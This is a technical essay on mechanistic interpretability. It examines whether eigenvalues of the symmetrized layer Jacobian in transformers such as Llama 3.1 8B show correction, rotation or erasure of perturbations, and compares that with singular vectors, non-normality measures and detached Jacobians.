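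| Cases | Vector | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Rayleigh quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With TLCM | Previous contribution | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| With TLCM | Contribution at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| With TLCM | Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |
| Without TLCM | Previous contribution | 18% | 28% | −0.125 |
| Without TLCM | Contribution at another token | 12% | 22% | −0.131 |
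| Without TLCM | Random direction | 3% | 11% | −0.131 |

The first row reproduces the two-peaked result. Its quotient also shows that the layer corrects a as a whole, which the histogram does not show. When a grows slightly, the next layer cancels about a third of the increase (−0.339), mostly through the MLP (−0.303).

The other two rows for the TLCM cases weaken the case that the layer targets what the previous layer has just written at this token. A contribution from another token has an even larger share of strongly negative eigenvalues, and the layer corrects it slightly more. A random direction shows a weaker form of the same pattern, but the layer corrects it nearly as much overall. The results were similar across eleven models. In all of them, the layer corrected the previous contribution more than a random direction, by 1% to 44%, but it corrected the previous contribution more than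 a contribution from another token in only three.

The result for the positive eigenvalues is different. In the TLCM cases, 29% of the top fifty eigenvalues for the previous contribution are above +0.25, compared with 16% for a contribution from another token. The difference has the same sign in all eleven models, and it also appears in the five that Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested again on sixteen other documents. If the next layer treats this token's contribution specially, it seems to do so by reinforcing more of its main components rather than by correcting them. However, the samples are small, with at most 50 cases per group, and the effect on the whole vector is slight.

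The two groups of cases also differ less in kind than the original histograms suggest. Without TLCM, 18% of the top eigenvalues for the previous contribution are still below −0.75 and 28% are above +0.25. The quotient of −0.125 shows a mild correction, although Patrawala and colleagues took the single peak at zero to mean that such layers hardly interact with the previous contribution. The quotient for random directions changes nearly as much between the groups, from −0.306 to −0.131. Selecting cases by how strongly two contributions oppose each other therefore seems to select layers and tokens at which the Jacobian contracts most directions. Eigenvalues alone can't show whether the strongly corrected directions contain features that the model has rejected.

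### Three thousand negative eigenvalues

Patrawala and colleagues report that about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of S are negative. The random networks of Bondanelli and Ostojic provide a baseline for how many to expect in a matrix without learned structure. When the entries of a large matrix are independent normal variables with mean zero, the eigenvalues of its symmetric part follow the *semicircle law*, a distribution shaped like a half circle centered on zero. About half of them, or 2,048, are therefore negative.

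The baseline of one half holds for any random matrix J that is as likely to occur as −J, whether or not its entries are normally distributed, because changing the sign of J changes the sign of every eigenvalue of S (leaving aside eigenvalues of exactly zero). An MLP whose output weights are random and distributed symmetrically about zero meets this condition, so the excess of roughly 950 negative eigenvalues reflects something the model acquired in training. Llama 3.1 8B isn't unusual in having such an excess. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62% and 78% of the eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative in the MLP Jacobians of ten models.

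An excess of negative eigenvalues is not by itself evidence of selection, though, because adding uniform attenuation to a random response can also produce it. Uniform attenuation removes the same extra fraction of every perturbation, which subtracts a constant from each eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues of the random response follow a semicircle distribution from −R to R and the constant is 0.37R, about 73% become negative, which is again close to 3,000 out of 4,096. This model can reproduce the number of negative eigenvalues but not the two peaks.

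The mean of the eigenvalues measures overall contraction more directly than their signs do. It equals the average Rayleigh quotient over random directions, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan estimated at −0.306 for the TLCM cases. In a typical TLCM case, the layer cancels about 30% of a small perturbation, averaged over random directions, though it reinforces perturbations in many individual directions.

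In the original paper's 2025 abstract, Patrawala and colleagues wrote that TLCM "actively corrects a small subspace and promotes other subspaces", but the introduction to the 2026 version describes the reinforced subspace as smaller than the corrected one. The eigenvalue counts support the later wording, since roughly 3,000 are negative and at most about 1,100 are positive. The earlier wording could still be right if "small" referred only to the directions that the layer cancels almost completely. The two peaks don't help settle this, because the researchers fixed the number of directions at fifty before they looked at the eigenvalues.

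## Two rival readings, from unsymmetrized eigenvalues and from singular vectors

The symmetric part S of the Jacobian omits rotation. Each of its eigenvectors is also a single direction, although changing a layer's input in one direction can change its output in another. The eigenvalues of the unsymmetrized Jacobian retain information about rotation, and the Jacobian's singular vectors separate the input direction from the output direction.

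### Positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying

By 2021, Elhage and colleagues had already interpreted the signs of unsymmetrized eigenvalues for attention heads in small transformers without MLPs. Attention heads are the units that operate in parallel within an attention sublayer. When a head attends to a token, it raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers the scores of others. This effect is linear for a fixed attention pattern, so a matrix M describes it. M has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary.

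An eigenvector of M with a positive eigenvalue represents a weighted set of tokens that raise one another's scores, such as plural words. A head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive therefore tends to copy, because attending to a token makes that token, or one like it, more likely to come next. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying. They also found that some heads that attend mostly to the current token have large negative eigenvalues in the matrix from the residual stream to the head's output. These heads may delete information from the stream.

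Elhage and colleagues warned that the eigenvectors of such a matrix need not be at right angles, so a head can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own score. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and M has rows (4, −3) and (2, −1). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's score by 1. The symmetric part of M has eigenvalues of about 4.05 and −1.05, and the negative one reveals the exception. Elhage and colleagues therefore took positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a head copies on average, but not as proof that it copies every token.

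The two readings can differ on individual directions, but not on whether the layer contracts or expands on average, as measured by the mean eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. J and S have the same diagonal, because the antisymmetric part of J has only zeros there, so their eigenvalues have the same mean. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's estimate of −0.306 for the mean eigenvalue of S in the TLCM cases is therefore also an estimate for J.

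Each eigenvalue of J also has its own link to S. Let v be an eigenvector of J with length one, possibly with complex entries, and let v* be its conjugate transpose. Then

λ = v\*Jv = v\*Sv + v\*Av.

v\*Sv is real and v\*Av is imaginary or zero, so the real part of λ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of S, and the imaginary part comes entirely from A. The real parts of J's eigenvalues therefore can't lie outside the range of S's eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues of S are negative, those of J must have negative real parts. The converse is false. In the ecosystem of Broda and colleagues, both eigenvalues of J were negative, but some disturbances grew at first.

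J's eigenvalues have one clear advantage, which is that they don't depend on how we measure length. The eigenvalues of S and the singular values of J, by contrast, can change if we stretch some axes of the residual stream.

### How much rotation the complex eigenvalues show

The best reason to use J's eigenvalues is that they can reveal rotation. Fernando and Guitchounts looked for rotation in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 passages from WikiText. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged block Jacobians came in complex-conjugate pairs, in every layer of every model. They concluded that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth.

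The percentage alone is weak evidence for this. A large n-by-n matrix of independent normal entries has only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average. For n = 4,096 that is about 51, which leaves 98.8% in complex pairs, so a matrix without learned structure would give nearly the same figure. Fernando and Guitchounts counted an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part was above one millionth. A pair such as 1 ± 0.00001i passes this test, although it corresponds to a turn of less than a thousandth of a degree.

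The angles are more informative than the count, and they depend on whether we include the skip connection. Suppose the update Jacobian has a pair of eigenvalues ±0.1i and acts on the corresponding plane as an ordinary scaled rotation. A perturbation in that plane then changes the update at right angles to the perturbation, by a tenth of its length. In the block Jacobian the pair becomes 1 ± 0.1i, so the perturbation leaves the layer turned by only about 6 degrees. Saying that the layer turns the perturbation by 90 degrees would therefore be misleading.

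Averaging across contexts can hide rotation, as it can hide correction, because rotations in opposite directions can cancel. The published spectra therefore do not show how much a layer rotates a perturbation at any one token.

### Non-normal does not mean rotational

To compare layers, Fernando and Guitchounts used a measure called *self-alignment*. They took the 64 input directions with the largest singular values and the 64 output directions paired with them, and calculated how much the subspaces spanned by the two sets overlap. A value of 1 means complete overlap. Two random subspaces of this size would score about 64/4,096, or 0.016.

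In Llama 3.1 8B, the self-alignment of the block Jacobian rises from about 0.04 near the start of the network to about 0.70 near the end, while that of the update Jacobian stays below about 0.20. The skip connection accounts for the increase, because the update Jacobian's Frobenius norm falls from 96% to 52% of the block Jacobian's. Training lowers self-alignment. In an untrained OLMo 3 7B, the middle layers average 0.95 because their block Jacobians are close to the identity. By the end of pretraining, they average 0.65.

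Fernando and Guitchounts describe the layers with the lowest self-alignment as nearly pure "rotators". They give a pure rotation the same score as a random pair of subspaces in the main text, but give every normal matrix a score of 1 in the appendix. These statements conflict because rotations are normal matrices.

The appendix is closer to the truth. Suppose a matrix turns vectors by 90 degrees within each of several perpendicular planes and stretches each plane by a different factor. The inputs that produce the largest responses lie in the most stretched planes, and so do the responses, so the self-alignment is 1 as long as the cutoff at 64 doesn't split a plane. If a matrix only rotates vectors, all its singular values are equal, so there is no unique top 64 to compare. Low self-alignment therefore indicates that a layer's strongest inputs and outputs lie in different subspaces, which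 is a sign of non-normality but doesn't establish whether the layer rotates vectors.

Small matrices show how the two properties come apart:

| Matrix, by rows | Normal? | Eigenvalues | Eigenvalues of symmetric part | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), (1, 0) | Yes | i, −i | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0) | No | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| (−1, 3), (0, 0.5) | No | −1, 0.5 | −1.93, 1.43 | 3.20, 0.16 |

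The last two matrices have real eigenvalues, so neither rotates a plane in the sense that complex eigenvalues describe, yet both are non-normal.

The *Henrici departure* estimates non-normality more directly. The squared magnitudes of a matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its squared entries if the matrix is normal, and to less if it isn't. The Henrici departure is the square root of the missing fraction. In Llama 3.1 8B it falls with depth from 0.91 to 0.47, so the eigenvalues account for about 17% of the sum of squared entries in the most non-normal early layers and 78% in the most normal late ones. They therefore leave out the most in the early part of the network, where adjacent layers often oppose each other strongly, and the least in late layers where the skip connection supplies much of the matrix.

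### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested how much the missing part matters when layers act in sequence. They used the Schur decomposition, which exists for every square matrix and writes the block Jacobian as

Q(Λ + N)Q\*.

Q changes to a new set of perpendicular axes, which may be complex. Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. The original matrix is normal exactly when N is zero. The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (0, 0.5) is already in this form, with −1 and 0.5 in Λ and the 3 in N.

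They multiplied N by a factor c in every layer, left Λ and Q unchanged, and then multiplied the matrices of all the layers together. The product estimates how a small perturbation at the bottom of the network affects the residual stream at the top. To count how many directions carry this effect, they computed the product's *effective rank*. If pᵢ is the share of each squared singular value in the total, the effective rank is

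exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A matrix with ten equal singular values and zeros elsewhere has an effective rank of 10.

| Model | Non-normal part removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | Non-normal part doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Setting c to 0 preserves all the complex eigenvalues and the rotation they describe, but the effective rank still rises about sixfold. So non-normality, not rotation, causes much of the narrowing. The skip connection does not explain the result, because removing the non-normal part of the update Jacobian alone had almost the same effect.

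The effective rank depends on the arrangement of N as well as its size. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced N in Llama with random entries of the same total size, the effective rank rose to about 216. When they kept N but replaced Q with random axes, it was 16.5, fairly close to the trained value. In OLMo, random axes raised it to 305, so the narrowing there also depends on the learned axes.

This is strong evidence against treating a layer's eigenvalues as a full description of what it does. Two stacks of layers can have identical eigenvalues at every depth and still differ sixfold in how many directions get through. But the eigenvalues and the changes of axes between layers together account for much of the narrowing. Without N, the effective rank in Llama is only 45 out of a possible 512, the number of directions the calculation kept. Q and N also depend on the order in which the decomposition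 lists the eigenvalues, so more than one normal matrix could remain at c = 0.

The experiment averaged Jacobians computed on tokens without context, then multiplied the averages. It did not change anything inside a running model. The product of these averages may not resemble the product for any particular text, so the figures describe a linear approximation rather than the network itself.

### What the layer reads and what it writes

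The strongest argument for singular vectors comes from a single MLP channel. Suppose its reader r and writer w are perpendicular unit vectors. If we consider only the channel's response to r, its Jacobian is wrᵀ, which maps r to w and every direction perpendicular to r to zero. This is the matrix (0, 0), (1, 0) in the table above, with r along the first axis and w along the second.

The singular vectors recover the channel exactly, with input direction r, output direction w and singular value 1. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are all zero, so they don't reveal the channel. The eigenvectors of the symmetric part, r + w and r − w, mix the input and output directions. Singular vectors are the natural choice for finding which feature a layer detects and which it writes in response.

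Singular values also rank directions by the size of the layer's whole response, whereas the eigenvalues of S rank them by only the part of the response that points along the perturbation.

Singular values are never negative, so they don't distinguish correction from reinforcement. But the paired vectors do. For the input direction vₖ, the response is σₖuₖ, and its component along vₖ is

vₖᵀJvₖ = σₖ(uₖ · vₖ).

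The layer corrects vₖ if the two vectors form an obtuse angle. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that singular value decompositions discard rotation. This is true of the singular values alone, but the full decomposition keeps the rotation. For the 90-degree turn, both singular values are 1, and each output direction is perpendicular to its input direction.

The signs of these pairs are harder to combine than the eigenvalues of S. If a perturbation mixes v₁ and v₂, part of the response to v₁ may point along v₂ or against it, so the layer may reinforce the mixture even if it corrects both directions separately. This limitation is acceptable for studying what the layer detects and writes, but S is better for dividing a perturbation into corrected and reinforced parts.

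### Whether layers share their singular vectors

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, used singular vectors to compare layers in more than 30 language models. They computed update Jacobians on prompts with their full context, and asked whether the directions that matter most for one layer also matter for another. Let J be the Jacobian of one layer, and let the columns of U′ and V′ be the top K output and input directions of another. They formed the matrix

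U′ᵀJV′.

If the two layers have the same leading singular vectors, this matrix is diagonal, with the first layer's largest singular values on the diagonal. The researchers call this *coupling*.

Coupling appeared in trained models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, for which many training checkpoints are available, it grew steadily during training and became strongest between nearby layers. Coupling also correlated with benchmark scores across models, and a straight-line fit accounted for 80% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.8). Aubry and colleagues found weaker relationships for parameter count and depth. But the models also differ in training data and methods, so the correlation does not show that coupling improves performance.

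A model with more even singular values can get a higher coupling score without any better alignment, which complicates comparisons between models. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the mismatch's size, measured as the square root of a sum of squares, to the sum of the top K singular values. If those singular values are all equal and the two layers have no directions in common, so that U′ᵀJV′ is zero, the score is 1 − 1/√K. This is about 0.68 for K = 10, and about 0.95 when K is a tenth of 4,096, the proportion behind the benchmark correlation. The plots of the matrices themselves, which show bright diagonals after training and none before, are better evidence that coupling exists.

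Fernando and Guitchounts report that alignment between adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B is 0.016 for block Jacobians and 0.019 for update Jacobians, close to the chance baseline of 0.016. This seems to contradict the coupling score results, but they compared the directions one layer writes with the directions the next layer reads, while the coupling score compares the layers' write directions with each other and their read directions with each other.

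The two results are compatible because a layer can share its leading directions with the layer before it without responding to what that layer writes. If two layers both read r and write w, with r and w at right angles, their singular vectors match perfectly and their coupling is complete. But the second layer is not sensitive to w, so the alignment between what the first layer writes and what the second reads is zero.

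Different definitions are enough to remove the contradiction, but they may not explain the whole difference between the results. If two layers had the same leading singular vectors, the alignment from one to the next would equal the self-alignment of either layer. In Fernando and Guitchounts' data, the self-alignment of the update Jacobian reaches nearly 0.20 in some layers of Llama, while the average alignment between layers is only 0.019, so the leading subspaces in those layers are unlikely to coincide fully. Aubry and colleagues also kept each prompt's context, whereas the other measurements come from averages over isolated tokens. Computing both measures on the same Jacobians would show how much each difference contributes.

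The near-chance result does not hold for every model. For the update Jacobians of the trained OLMo 3 7B, alignment from one layer to the next averages 0.060, or 3.8 times the baseline, and reaches 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. Training therefore seems to create some coordination between what one layer writes and what the next reads, at least in this model. The Llama result fits better with Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that layers correct contributions from other tokens about as much as the contribution the previous layer has just written.

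Aubry and colleagues also use coupling to explain why the residual vector grows roughly exponentially with depth. This explanation assumes that each layer's input and output directions are the same, so that J ≈ USUᵀ, where S here is their diagonal matrix of singular values. Such a matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so no layer could correct any perturbation. This conflicts with the roughly 3,000 negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part that Patrawala and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, and with the low self-alignment of update Jacobians. Aubry and colleagues' measurements of coupling between layers don't depend on the assumption, but their explanation of exponential growth does.

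### A matrix that rebuilds the output

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, decoded singular vectors into words, but took them from a different matrix, the *detached Jacobian*. It is computed for a given text, with one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding (the vector that represents it before the first layer) by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector, which determines the next-token scores. The relative error is below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

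This works because each operation in these models multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input. Attention, for example, multiplies vectors by attention weights, and RMSNorm divides a vector by its size. Golden runs the model normally, then freezes the attention weights, the vector sizes used by RMSNorm and the gates inside the MLPs at the values they took on that text. The remaining computation is linear, and automatic differentiation returns its matrix.

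The result differs from the model's derivative because a perturbation in the real model also changes the frozen factors. For example, Swish, a function used in many MLPs, multiplies its input x by a gate, sigmoid(x). At x = −2, the gate is about 0.119 and the output is about −0.238. The frozen slope equals the gate, so multiplying it by −2 gives the output exactly, but the derivative is about −0.091. If x rises to −1.9, the output falls by about 0.009, as the derivative predicts, whereas the frozen slope predicts a rise of about 0.012.

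The two slopes have opposite signs, so a detached Jacobian could make a layer appear to reinforce a perturbation that it corrects. The difference is even greater for an MLP sublayer. Because of layernorm blindness, the true derivative along the input x is practically zero, but the detached Jacobian maps x to the sublayer's entire output. The detached Jacobian describes how the output is composed at one point, not how the output would change.

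Golden states explicitly that the detached matrix holds only at the input it was computed for. The first version of the paper also limits the match to the exact input and describes the ordinary Jacobian as the local linear approximation, although its title, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), could suggest that the matrix also works for nearby inputs.

The decoded vectors still help show how the frozen computation uses its input. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the leading input directions in Llama 3.2 3B resemble the embeddings of words in the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin". The leading output directions correspond to possible next words, including "most" and "first". Golden contrasts this with image denoisers, in which input and output directions are similar. A denoiser returns a cleaned-up version of its input, while a language model predicts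 the next word from the preceding ones.

Applying the method to intermediate layers gave unintelligible words from early layers and recognizable ones from later layers. In Qwen 3 14B, related words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" were clear by layer 25. In a pilot test on three models, Golden computed a detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied it to unrelated texts, mixing the result into the model's normal activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, then described a Golden Gate Bridge trail in the Grand Canyon. The published table gives one example per model and no comparison with other matrices of similar size, so the test is only an early indication that the matrices carry usable concepts.

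Across many layers, both kinds of Jacobian concentrate on a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts take this agreement as strong evidence that transformers funnel information into those directions, but the two results may have different causes. Unlike a derivative, a detached Jacobian has to reproduce the full output, and this requirement alone can give one direction great weight. Fernando and Guitchounts also point out that detached Jacobians can't measure sensitivity to perturbations, which is what corrected and reinforced directions describe.

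### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens does use true derivatives, but it measures effects on the model's output rather than amplification by a single layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) computes how a change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. It averages these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts, then converts the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A high score means that a direction tends to make the model output that token, immediately or later. The score doesn't show which layer strengthened or weakened the direction on the way, and the averaging removes effects specific to one context. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and its basic form finds only concepts that a single token can express.

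## Whether a near-zero eigenvalue means untouched and minus one means erased

Patrawala and colleagues describe eigenvectors of S with eigenvalues near zero as mostly untouched, and they take the peak near −1 to mean that the layer reverses the corresponding features entirely. Both descriptions are about the layer's whole effect on a direction, but an eigenvalue of S measures only the part of the response that lies along that direction. There would be no other part if J were symmetric, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that the update Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B are non-normal, and therefore not symmetric, at every depth.

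### The response at right angles

If v is a unit eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, then the response to v is Jv = λv + Av. The vector Av, called the *off-axis response* to v, is perpendicular to v. The layer therefore changes v in the residual stream to (1 + λ)v + Av, whose squared length is (1 + λ)² + ‖Av‖².

| λ | Length of Av | Length after the layer | Angle from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0° |
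| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 45° |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90° |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 90° |

"Untouched" fits only the first row, and "erased" fits only the third. In the second row, the update Jacobian is a 90-degree turn. Every direction is then neutral, even though the contribution changes by as much as the perturbation.

A random matrix gives a baseline for how large an off-axis response to expect without learned structure. If the entries of J are independent normal variables with mean zero, S and A are independent, so A acts on the eigenvectors of S as it would on any other directions. When the eigenvalues of S run from −R to R, the length of Av is close to R/2 for every unit eigenvector v, including the neutral ones. For example, if the strongest correction were −1, a neutral direction would produce an off-axis response about half its own length. We therefore shouldn't expect a weak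 response just because an eigenvalue is near zero.

The length of Av also limits how much the layer moves onto v from elsewhere. Suppose a later component reads the residual stream by taking its dot product with v. For a perturbation Δ, it reads

v · (I + J)Δ = (1 + λ)(v · Δ) − (Av) · Δ.

At λ = −1 the first term vanishes, so the component no longer depends on the part of Δ that lay along v. It may still be as large as ‖Av‖ times the length of Δ, because the layer adds contributions from directions perpendicular to v.

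### Three layers with misleading eigenvalues

If the update Jacobian J has rows (−1, −3) and (3, −1), averaging it with its transpose cancels the threes and leaves S = −I. Every direction then has eigenvalue −1 and counts as fully corrected. But the block Jacobian I + J has rows (0, −3) and (3, 0), so it turns each vector by 90 degrees and triples its length. The layer removes a perturbation's component along its original direction, as the eigenvalue guarantees, but adds a component three times as large at right angles. The eigenvalues of J, −1 ± 3i, show the rotation. The cosine similarity between a perturbation and the update's response to it is −1/√10, or about −0.32, so a layer can strongly amplify a perturbation even when this cosine is clearly negative.

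The second example is the single MLP channel with Jacobian wrᵀ, which reads r and writes the perpendicular direction w. Its symmetric part has eigenvalue +1/2 along r + w and −1/2 along r − w, although the channel neither removes nor strengthens what it detects. It counts as correcting r − w only because it responds to the r component by adding w, which cancels the −w. The channel responds most strongly to r, yet r has a Rayleigh quotient of zero.

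Real networks contain channels of this kind. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of MLP neurons in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. An "enrichment" neuron writes roughly the direction it detects, a "depletion" neuron writes roughly the opposite, and an "orthogonal output" neuron writes a direction it does not detect. The eigenvalues of S do not separate these classes cleanly. If a channel has strength s and its reader and writer have cosine similarity c, the symmetric part of its Jacobian has eigenvalues

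s(c + 1)/2 and s(c − 1)/2,

with zeros elsewhere. Unless c is exactly 1 or −1, one is positive and the other negative. Gerstner and Schütze set their cutoff for enrichment at c = 0.5, where the eigenvalues are 0.75s and −0.25s. Taken alone, a neuron at that cutoff would reinforce one direction and correct another, a third as strongly.

They also found that enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more toward depletion. This seems to conflict with TLCM being strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. One possible explanation is the gates in these MLPs. Each neuron multiplies its linear reading of the input by Swish of a second reading, the gate, and Swish is slightly negative when its input is negative. Some enrichment neurons have a gate vector perpendicular to their other two weight vectors. When the gate reading is weakly negative, such a neuron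 subtracts the direction it would otherwise add. The weights alone therefore don't determine whether a neuron reinforces or corrects.

Perpendicular channels could even imitate the two-peaked histogram from Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose a layer weakened every direction by a quarter and also had many channels of strength 1.5, with all their readers and writers at right angles to one another:

J = −0.25 I + 1.5(w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + …).

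Each channel then gives S one eigenvalue of −0.25 − 0.75 = −1 and one of −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5, which is where Patrawala and colleagues found their peaks. Yet no channel in this layer erases the feature it detects. An eigenvector with eigenvalue −1 leaves the layer as a perpendicular vector with three-quarters of its original length. Nothing suggests that Llama's layers have this exact form, but the histogram can't rule it out. Measuring the off-axis responses could, because they would have length 0.75 at both peaks in this layer but would be near zero at the −1 peak in a layer that erased those directions.

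The third example is layernorm blindness. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the Jacobian of RMSNorm, without its learned weights, as

(√D / ‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

where D is the number of entries in x. The second factor removes the component of any perturbation along x. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) proves the same property for any normalization that ignores positive rescaling. Since Jx = 0 for a single sublayer (apart from the effect of the stabilizing constant), a small perturbation along x passes through truly untouched.

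The symmetric part can give a very different impression, because

Sx = (Jx + Jᵀx)/2 = Jᵀx/2,

and Jᵀx need not be zero. Take x = (1, 0) and the update Jacobian with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). S has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1), and x is an equal mixture of the two. Judging by the eigenvalues, the layer doubles one component of x and erases the other, so that (1, 1) should come out. What comes out is (1, 0), because the off-axis responses of the two eigenvectors cancel the apparent changes. When the overall Rayleigh quotient is zero, then, eigenvalues of opposite sign reveal opposing effects only if the off-axis responses are small.

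In a whole layer, with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP, the response to lengthening x can be nonzero. The attention sublayer's contribution stays the same, so it makes up a smaller share of the MLP's input. The MLP responds as it would if that contribution were slightly smaller.

### When a corrected perturbation grows

Expanding the squared length of a perturbation after the layer shows when S is enough to predict growth:

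‖(I + J)Δ‖² = ‖Δ‖² + ΔᵀJΔ + ΔᵀJᵀΔ + ‖JΔ‖²

= ‖Δ‖² + 2ΔᵀSΔ + ‖JΔ‖².

The middle term is negative for a corrected perturbation, but the last term is never negative. If the response is 1% as long as the perturbation, the last term is only 0.0001 times the squared length of Δ, while the middle term can reach 0.02 times that squared length. In that case, S nearly always determines whether the perturbation grows. In a system that changes continuously, the last term vanishes as the time step shrinks, so ecologists can calculate the initial growth rate from the symmetric part alone.

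A layer that responds strongly can correct a perturbation and lengthen it at the same time. Let c be the cosine similarity between Δ and JΔ, and let g be the length of JΔ divided by the length of Δ. The layer multiplies the squared length of the perturbation by

1 + 2gc + g²,

so a corrected perturbation grows whenever g exceeds 2|c|. At a cosine of −0.2, a response 0.4 times as long as the perturbation is already enough to prevent any shrinkage. The greatest possible shrinkage at that cosine occurs at g = 0.2, and it is only 2% of the length.

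The Rayleigh quotient of −0.339 that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured along the previous layer's contribution has the same limitation. The layer reduces the total length of a small increase in that contribution only if its response is less than about 0.82 times as long as the increase, and we can't tell from the quotient alone whether it is.

Averaged over random directions, the layer multiplies a vector's squared length by 1 + 2m + ρ², where m is the mean eigenvalue of S and ρ is the Frobenius norm of J (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by that of the identity. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) calls ρ the branch-to-skip ratio and uses it to study how much rank survives through the depth of a network. For a randomly initialized ReLU feedforward block with standard weight scales and a residual stream with entries of typical size 1, Everett's formula gives ρ = √0.5,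 or about 0.71. The mean eigenvalue is zero on average, so S shows no net correction or reinforcement, but the squared length still increases by half on average, which is about 22% in length.

The same formula suggests that J is far from small in the early layers of a trained model. If the mean eigenvalue lies between −0.3 and 0, the ratios of Frobenius norms that Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama 3.1 8B imply that ρ is between 2.3 and 3.6 where the update Jacobian's share is highest, and between 0.38 and 0.61 in the late layers, where it is lowest. These values come from isolated tokens rather than full contexts, but they suggest that neglecting the last term of the growth identity is risky, especially early in the network.

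For discrete-time systems, z(t + 1) = Mz(t), Verdy and Caswell define reactivity as the natural logarithm of the largest singular value of M. For a transformer layer, M is the block Jacobian I + J. In the first example above, both singular values of I + J are 3, so the discrete-time reactivity is log 3, or about 1.10, and perturbations grow. Applying the continuous-time formula to J gives −1, the largest eigenvalue of S, which would suggest that all perturbations shrink.

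Singular values also give the correct test for erasure. A layer erases Δ if and only if (I + J)Δ = 0, which requires I + J to have a singular value of zero and is equivalent to Δ being an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue −1. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (0, 0.5) erases the vector (1, 0), although neither eigenvalue of its symmetric part S is −1. A perturbation along the most strongly corrected direction, where S has an eigenvalue of about −1.93, leaves the layer 76% longer than it entered. Erasure still requires the lowest eigenvalue of S to be −1 or below, because an erased perturbation has a Rayleigh quotient of −1.

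Replacing the eigenvalues of S with those of J would fix the test for complete erasure but not the problem of growth. Trefethen (2018), in *Nonnormality and pseudospectra*, warns that eigenvalues and eigenvectors lose significance for highly non-normal matrices. In the standard example, water flowing through a pipe, the eigenvalues of the linearized equations predict stable flow at any speed, but fast flows become turbulent in practice. Because these equations are non-normal, some small disturbances grow enormously before they would decay, and nonlinear effects take over during that growth.

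### Where symmetrizing loses nothing

These examples don't invalidate the test that motivated S. For small perturbations, ΔᵀSΔ still has the same sign as the cosine similarity between Δ and the layer's response, if the response is nonzero. In the first example, the response points partly against every perturbation. If a researcher adds a small multiple of v to the stream and measures it with a probe along v, the layer also multiplies the probe's reading of that addition by exactly 1 + λ.

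Bilinear MLPs are a case where nobody needs the antisymmetric part at all. Each hidden unit in such an MLP multiplies two linear readings of the same input and applies no other nonlinearity. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the output along any chosen direction as xᵀBx, where the interaction matrix B specifies how pairs of input entries combine. Because the same x stands on both sides, the antisymmetric part of B always contributes zero. Replacing B with its symmetric part changes no output for any input, and the eigenvectors then describe the computation completely:

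xᵀBx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

In small classifiers of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues could discard all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit while losing about 0.01% in accuracy. Many of the eigenvectors they kept looked like strokes of the digit.

This method's success doesn't carry over to layer Jacobians, because both sides of B stand for inputs, while J has an input side and an output side. The product ΔᵀJΔ has Δ on both sides only because the definition of correction measures the output along Δ. A later layer may read the output along another direction u, and then the relevant number is uᵀJΔ, which does depend on the antisymmetric part of J. Even a bilinear MLP generally has an asymmetric Jacobian.

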